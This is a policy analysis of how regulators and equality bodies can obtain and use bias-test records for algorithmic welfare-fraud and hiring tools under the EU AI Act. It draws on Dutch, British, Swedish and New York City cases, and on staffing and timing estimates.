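In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published their own analysis of data obtained from the inspectorate. The model had disproportionately selected women and people with a foreign background, a low income or no degree. Six years had passed since an official body first had the evidence. The inspectorate had enough access to find the problem but couldn't make the agency fix it.

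### What tests by group can miss

#### Groups and combinations

A test can reveal a gap only for groups that someone chose to measure. Amsterdam's analysts looked hard for bias but overlooked parents. DWP's 2025 assessment measured only one protected characteristic, age. The department asks claimants optional questions about their other characteristics, but it uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group respond. Too few of the people flagged had answered.

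That rule is reasonable because people who answer may differ from people who don't. But it also means DWP can't tell Parliament whether the model disadvantages disabled people or ethnic minorities. DWP fairly stressed that a reported illness isn't the same as a disability in law. It also stated that nationality isn't a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race as including nationality.

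Most providers may have a narrower view of the risks than Amsterdam did. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop and use high-risk AI systems. They tended to focus on data protection and, to a lesser extent, discrimination, and often had no systematic way to assess effects on other rights. A regulator shouldn't assume that a risk is absent just because it isn't in the provider's records.

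Harm to people with a particular combination of traits is even harder to detect. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned the city that correcting the overall bias against migrants could still leave a bias against migrant women. His concern is credible because the gap in Rotterdam's results was much larger for migrant mothers than for women or for people with poor Dutch.

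Nobody can test every combination of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, so a test on 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten people per combination. A company that checked 100 groups the tool treated equally would still expect about five to show a "significant" gap by chance at the usual 95% level. A sensible regulator would ask for a short list of combinations, chosen in advance from complaints and from what equality bodies know, and check any gap on fresh data.

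#### Proxies

Removing a trait from the inputs doesn't remove its influence. Amsterdam's model wasn't given people's nationality, but at first it wrongly flagged those with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, because other inputs were correlated with nationality.

The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, had unusually good access to DWP's model, visiting the department and seeing classified data. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the visit assured the IMA that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and it closed the case in August without further action.

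The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, even though nationality was not among its inputs. The IMA's conclusion could still be right, since it had discussed DWP's published assessment with the department and EU citizens may fare better than other foreign nationals. But the IMA's summary contains no figures for EU citizens, and nobody else can check the classified ones. A regulator investigating a hiring tool should ask for outcomes by group even if the company can prove that the tool never receives the trait.

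#### Outdated records and changes in use

Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. The version last changed in September 2025 still gave the city's view from before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. A regulator that relied on this entry would have missed the result that ended the project.

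Even an up-to-date test may not predict how a system will behave in use. More than half the cases in Amsterdam's training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This difference probably explains why the model flagged too many applicants in the pilot, but not why the bias changed direction.

Even a good model can produce wrong results if its data is bad. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group that requested impact assessments and bias analyses from ten municipalities, gives the example of someone who used to have too much money for benefits but now qualifies. If the municipality hasn't updated its records, the algorithm will wrongly treat that person as ineligible.

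Wrong decisions are also harder to identify in hiring. A welfare agency can investigate a flagged claim and learn whether the flag was right, but an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The provider therefore needs another way to decide who counts as well-qualified, and often uses recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters undervalued disabled applicants, the test will count some of the tool's wrong rejections as correct, and the group figures will look better than they should.

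### The limits on using sensitive data

To test for bias against disabled people or ethnic minorities, a company needs data that EU privacy law gives special protection. Article 4a allows the company to use this data only where strictly necessary and requires it to delete the data later. Until then, the company must restrict reuse, apply strong security such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and control and document who has access.

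The special rules don't cover data on age, sex or income, or on nationality in itself, because these aren't special categories under EU privacy law. Ordinary data protection rules still apply, but a provider can't cite Article 4a as a reason for not testing how its hiring tool treats older applicants.

The permission to use sensitive data to look for bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that deployers can introduce bias too. An employer could now use health data to check whether its hiring tool puts disabled applicants at a disadvantage, but the new paragraph expressly creates no duty to do so. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias once the main rules start to apply, and may already use sensitive data to prepare.

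Disability organisations are among the critics of this change, although it should make bias against disabled people easier to detect. The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* objects that companies don't need people's consent and will often decide for themselves how much data they need. The Forum fears that companies will use bias testing as a pretext to collect valuable data, such as recordings of people with atypical speech. The worry is reasonable because the safeguards depend on someone checking them, and a regulator that never reads the documentation won't know whether a company deleted the data.

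More than 80 children's and mental health organisations and experts wanted the legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the final text doesn't exclude it. An exclusion would have protected children's privacy but made some kinds of bias harder to find in systems used on children, such as those that assess pupils.

The data may also be missing even where its use is permitted. DWP already asks claimants about their characteristics, and too few answer. Job applicants may be even less willing to disclose a disability to a company that is helping an employer decide whether to reject them. A provider could instead pay disabled volunteers to take part in tests. They would know what the data was for and could refuse, which would answer part of the Forum's objection. However, volunteers may not resemble real applicants.

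### Documents and hands-on testing

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its documentation and code almost immediately. The journalists could see how the model worked and what the city believed about its fairness, but they couldn't verify the city's figures without data on real outcomes. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that EU privacy law barred the city from sharing that data.

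As a compromise, the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. The totals covered eight groupings, including gender, citizenship and parenthood, at three stages of the project and for the model before and after its correction. The tests revealed the bias against parents.

The method was slow and depended on trust, since the city could have changed the numbers, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had. The city also couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from those in its own bias report. These differences didn't change the main findings. If a cooperative city had this trouble after a year or two, a regulator that opens a file after five years should expect more. Providers should keep the code for each test and a list of the records it used, as well as the results.

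A similar arrangement could help under the AI Act. If an equality body wrote the tests and the company ran them under the market surveillance authority's supervision, the body would get counts for each group without anyone outside the company handling the sensitive data. Fundamental rights bodies can already request technical testing when the documents are insufficient, and this arrangement would fit within that power.

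The journalists in Rotterdam could run the model as often as they liked, so they discovered how it treated combinations of traits that no document listed. But without records of which people in the data had actually broken the rules, they couldn't calculate how often the model wrongly flagged each group.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only feed inputs to a system and observe its outputs will miss faults that they could find with access to its internal workings, its documentation and its developers' own test results. The paper makes this argument on technical grounds and does not experimentally compare auditors with and without documents. The Dutch cases offer some practical support for the argument, because each audit was weakest where the auditors lacked one kind of access.

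A regulator of hiring tools needs to read the company's test records and then run its own tests, such as submitting pairs of CVs that differ in one trait. Without the records, it would have to guess which of hundreds of traits to vary. It can't rely on the records alone because they cover only the groups the company thought of.

### When access protects people

No outside body in any of the four cases read the test records and stopped the system before it affected anyone. Amsterdam came closest, but the city found the bias itself. Rotterdam's auditors helped end a system that had already run for years. In Britain and Sweden, official bodies had evidence of disparities, but the models stayed in use.

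Four cases are too few to measure how often access to test records protects people. They are also skewed, because journalists investigate systems they suspect and hear less about problems that an agency quietly fixes. They do suggest that access protects people better when the developer has measured the right groups, the reader can check the figures against real outcomes, and someone has both the power and a reason to stop the system. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities that power, which the Swedish inspectorate lacked, but doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

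Stopping a system isn't always an improvement. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, according to the city's own analysis. The city knew this only because it had tested its staff in the same way as the model. A provider of a hiring tool could also test the recruiters whose decisions the tool will influence, but the AI Act doesn't expressly require it to. Without that comparison, a regulator can establish that a tool treats disabled applicants worse than others, but not whether disabled applicants would be better off without it.

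Regulators' access to test records under the AI Act could matter more for hiring tools than it would have in these four welfare cases. Journalists and charities obtained the welfare records mainly through freedom of information laws, which generally don't let them demand files from a private software company. If no authority asks for that company's test logs, a rejected applicant is unlikely to learn what they contain.

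## Whether authorities can use the records in time

An authority can request the hiring tool's test logs only if its government has appointed it, and it can use them only if someone on its staff understands them. All four positions on access assume that both conditions are met.

### Which authorities exist

*Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) reported that most Member States were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for appointing market surveillance authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website about the AI Act, made a later count on 17 June 2026 that also covers notifying authorities, which approve and monitor notified bodies.

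| Progress by 17 June 2026 | Member States |
|---|---|
| Had appointed both kinds of authority | 9 |
| Had appointed one kind, or had announced or drafted plans | 12 |
| Had appointed neither | 6 |

Two countries in the middle row have since moved up, bringing the row above to 11 of 27. Sweden's government assigned the work to its telecoms regulator, data protection authority, financial supervisor and other agencies, according to Regeringskansliet's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt Al-förordningen* (2026), dated five days before the count. In Germany, a law made the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority and central complaints office from 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

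Even this number is uncertain. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because a 2025 law named its digital agency as the main authority. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report from August, found that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law covers only the parts of the Act that applied at the time, such as the bans.

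Other lists of authorities appear incomplete. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries, which is probably too low, since Ireland alone has appointed 15. The European Commission's list had contact points for only eight states in March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). In April, the list still had no entry for Finland, where a law had named the authorities in January. A rejected applicant in Helsinki could not have used it to find out where to complain.

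States are much further along in naming fundamental rights bodies. All 27 have done so, and the institute's country entries add up to about 213 bodies. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named 62 of these but had no market surveillance authority in June, so under the 2026 amendment those bodies had no national authority to send requests to. This supports direct access, because a body that could write to the company wouldn't have to wait for its government to create an intermediary. The harm so far is small, since the first files aren't due until December 2027. If an authority is still missing then, no request that depends on it can go through.

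Spain, Germany and Belgium have 20 rights bodies each, while Hungary has named only its data protection authority. A Hungarian who suspects discrimination by a hiring tool may therefore have to rely on a privacy regulator to get the tool's testing records.

### Staff and money

The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff, money and technical resources, but sets no figures. Governments don't appear to have published comparable figures for this work. Equinet and ENNHRI, the rights bodies' networks, don't appear to have surveyed their members about it.

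The available staffing figures are for the AI Office, whose model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people and found that staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement. These teams mainly deal with general-purpose models, so their size is a poor guide to how many officials could examine a hiring tool.

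Legislators evidently saw a risk of understaffing at the AI Office. The preamble to the European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), asks the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. In Germany, *KI-MIG*, a statement from the testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, called for the government to build up supervision quickly. The association's members might gain business from stricter supervision, but the new German authority does have to learn the job before the first files arrive.

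As a rough estimate, an authority with four people who can read technical documentation could review 88 sets of records a year. This assumes that each person works 220 days a year, that a careful review takes one person ten days, and that the team does nothing else. If companies filed 500 sets a year before sale, the team could review fewer than one in five.

A staff shortage would do more damage to an approval system, where each unread file keeps a product off the market, than to a system that only requires companies to file their records. Software could pick out the worst files for staff to read, but only if companies reported the results for each group in a standard format.

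The shortage also matters where access depends on one authority. The European Disability Forum warned that an overstretched authority could leave rights bodies unable to protect marginalised groups.

### What happened in New York City

New York City has the longest experience of enforcing a law on hiring tools. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

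The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could publish an audit with perfect ratios for a tool that gives lower scores to people who have been ill.

Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports by early November 2024.

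Two reviews looked at compliance with New York City's AI hiring law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search employers' websites for audits and notices. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city agency that enforces the law, and the Comptroller's staff re-examined companies the agency had already checked. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the Comptroller's findings.

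| Reviewer | Companies examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student investigators | 391 | 18 had published an audit, 13 a notice to applicants |
| City agency | 32 | 1 case of non-compliance |
| State Comptroller | The same 32 | At least 17 potential cases of non-compliance |

The 373 employers for which the students found no audit didn't necessarily break the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if its tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, for example because the tool's score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or concluded that it didn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

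An EU provider would find this argument harder to make, because a tool that ranks applicants can't be exempt and providers must register the hiring tools they do exempt.

The gap between the city's one case and the Comptroller's 17 is more worrying because both reviewers had the same public documents. The 17 were potential problems, not proven breaches, and one company may account for several. Still, the agency clearly missed a lot. According to DLA Piper, agency staff didn't use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The agency couldn't rely on complaints to alert it either. When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

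Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at a firm that advises employers, likewise describe the enforcement gaps as significant. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised staff training, written procedures, better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement as a result, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, though it sells compliance advice and so has an interest in predicting this. The demonstrations would address a real weakness, since a published summary can't show how an employer uses a tool.

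The New York evidence weakens the case for filing records before sale. The documents there were public, which goes further than filing, and the regulator still overlooked problems in them. The evidence also weakens the case for relying on a single authority, because the regulator's mistakes came to light only when another public body, the Comptroller, checked the same companies. A second authority could make such a check if it had direct access to the records, or if the first authority always passed on the complete file. Either way, it would need time and skill comparable to the Comptroller's, which a small equality body may not have.

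The Comptroller found the problems in short public summaries, and companies could cite this to argue for disclosing less. But the summaries can't show whether their figures are true. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that New York's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect. Two auditors could publish the same ratio after checks of very different quality, and a regulator would need the underlying records to tell the checks apart.

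### Making a file readable

An official who does open the hiring tool's file may find a table with 1,000 rows and columns named "pct_rank", "qual" and "gap_m". The table is in a machine-readable format, which the 2026 amendment entitles rights bodies to receive. A discrimination lawyer still couldn't use it without knowing that "pct_rank" is an applicant's position in the ranking, "gap_m" is the number of months out of work, and "qual" records whether a recruiter once invited that person to an interview. The last definition matters most, because it means that past recruiters' decisions determine who counts as well-qualified.

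The amended law also requires accessible language. A rights body could reasonably argue that this covers codes and column names as well as the choice between, say, Spanish and English. In practice, an accessible file for the hiring tool would contain at least:

- a short explanation of what the company tested, which groups it compared and what it found, in a language the body's staff can read;
- a table of results with the number of people in each group;
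- the data for individual applicants, with names removed;
- a key to every column and code, and the version of the tool that produced the results.

The equality body needs the individual data as well as the explanation, because the company chooses what to count in the explanation. Suppose only five of the 40 well-qualified applicants with a long illness had declared a disability on a form, and the tool ranked all five in the top half. The company could truthfully write that it found no problem for applicants with a declared disability. With the individual data, the equality body could look at everyone who mentioned a long illness and find the 12 in the bottom half.

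IHREC also wanted to prevent anyone from answering a request for a plain version with raw data, but the amended law no longer guarantees an accessible format.

A market surveillance authority with engineers is better placed than an equality body to explain the records, which favours giving access through one authority. This arrangement becomes a disadvantage if the authority sends its explanation instead of the data. An AI model could also do much of the translating and explaining, provided the equality body can run it without sending applicants' data to another company.

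### One complaint by two routes

Suppose a rejected applicant complains to an equality body, which needs to get the hiring tool's file from a small software company. The table compares how long this would take under the 2024 text, if that text is read as allowing direct requests, and under the amended law. The Act sets no fixed deadline for any step, so every number of weeks is an assumption.

| Step | Limit in the AI Act | Direct access | Through the authority |
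|---|---|---|---|
| Equality body examines the complaint and requests the file | None | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Authority checks whether it has the file | "Without undue delay" | – | 2 weeks |
| Authority writes to the company | "Without undue delay" | – | 1 week |
| Company sends the file | None | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Authority forwards it | "Without undue delay" | – | 2 weeks |
| Equality body reads it | None | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
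| Equality body obtains missing parts | No fixed limit | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Authority organises a technical test | "Reasonable time" | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Total | | 24 weeks | 31 weeks |

The most important date is when the equality body finishes its first reading and knows which of the tool's automatic logs it needs. On these assumptions, it reaches that point 10 weeks after the complaint with direct access and 15 weeks after it through the authority. If the applicant waited 13 weeks after the rejection before complaining, the body would be ready 23 or 28 weeks after the rejection. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is about 26 weeks, so only direct access would be fast enough, unless the company had already agreed to keep them longer.

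The result changes easily. If the company ignored a direct letter for four weeks and the equality body then turned to the authority, the equality body would finish reading in week 19, four weeks later than if it had gone to the authority first.

If the authority already had the file, it wouldn't need to contact the company, and the equality body would finish reading in week 10, the same as with direct access. This is a good argument for filing before sale, even if nobody at the authority reads the file when it arrives.

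### Remedies for a lack of capacity

#### Shared experts and testing centres

Equality bodies and market surveillance authorities could share a technical team instead of each hiring their own. IHREC recommended formal channels of cooperation among these bodies and data protection authorities. At EU level, a scientific panel of independent experts can already advise market surveillance authorities on request, according to Marcelin, and the 2026 amendment simplified the fees that governments may have to pay for its advice.

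In New York, the city agency could have consulted the technology office but didn't. A cooperation agreement should therefore require, not just allow, officials to consult the technical team whenever a case involves test data, because an official who can't read the data may not realise that something is wrong with it.

A shared testing centre would spread the cost further. Article 84 of the Act provides for EU testing support structures that advise market surveillance authorities. One centre could build the software that submits pairs of CVs to a hiring tool, and every country could use it, with small countries gaining most. The centre would still need people who know each labour market, since a gap that looks odd on a Finnish CV may be normal on a Portuguese one. Authorities could also end up waiting in a queue for its help.

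Shared teams and centres mainly support access through one authority, because rights bodies can't ask the panel or the testing structures for help themselves. Rights bodies would benefit only if that authority asked on their behalf.

#### Fixed times and early warnings

Fixed response times would also improve the single channel. If a national agreement gave the authority one week to contact the company and one week to forward the reply, the equality body in the example would finish reading in week 12 instead of week 15. The authority could set a deadline for the company in its request.

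A busy authority might meet a strict deadline by forwarding files unread. That would be welcome for documents, because an official who hasn't read a file has little opportunity to filter it. A strict deadline is riskier for technical tests, since the authority might run a small, careless test to finish on time.

The early alerts to rights bodies that IHREC proposed would require even fewer resources. From December 2027, public bodies and some companies must send the authority their fundamental rights impact assessments, and it could automatically forward each one that identifies a risk to a protected group. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

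Most private employers don't have to write an assessment, so their use of the hiring tool wouldn't trigger that kind of alert. Rights bodies would need early alerts even if they had direct access to the records.

#### Money for equality bodies

EU Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 require governments to give equality bodies adequate human, technical and financial resources. IHREC argued that work under Article 77 adds to these bodies' tasks, so their funding should rise. Equality bodies can use this legal argument in budget talks, but the directives don't set an amount. They also don't cover market surveillance authorities or rights bodies without an equality mandate.

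Extra money for equality bodies would make the most difference to direct access, because a body that can't analyse the records gains little from receiving them. But if each of the 213 rights bodies hired an analyst, some of those analysts might see only one or two files a year. A government with a limited budget would probably get more from one shared team, provided that rights bodies had a guaranteed share of its time and the market surveillance authority couldn't decide alone which cases the team took.
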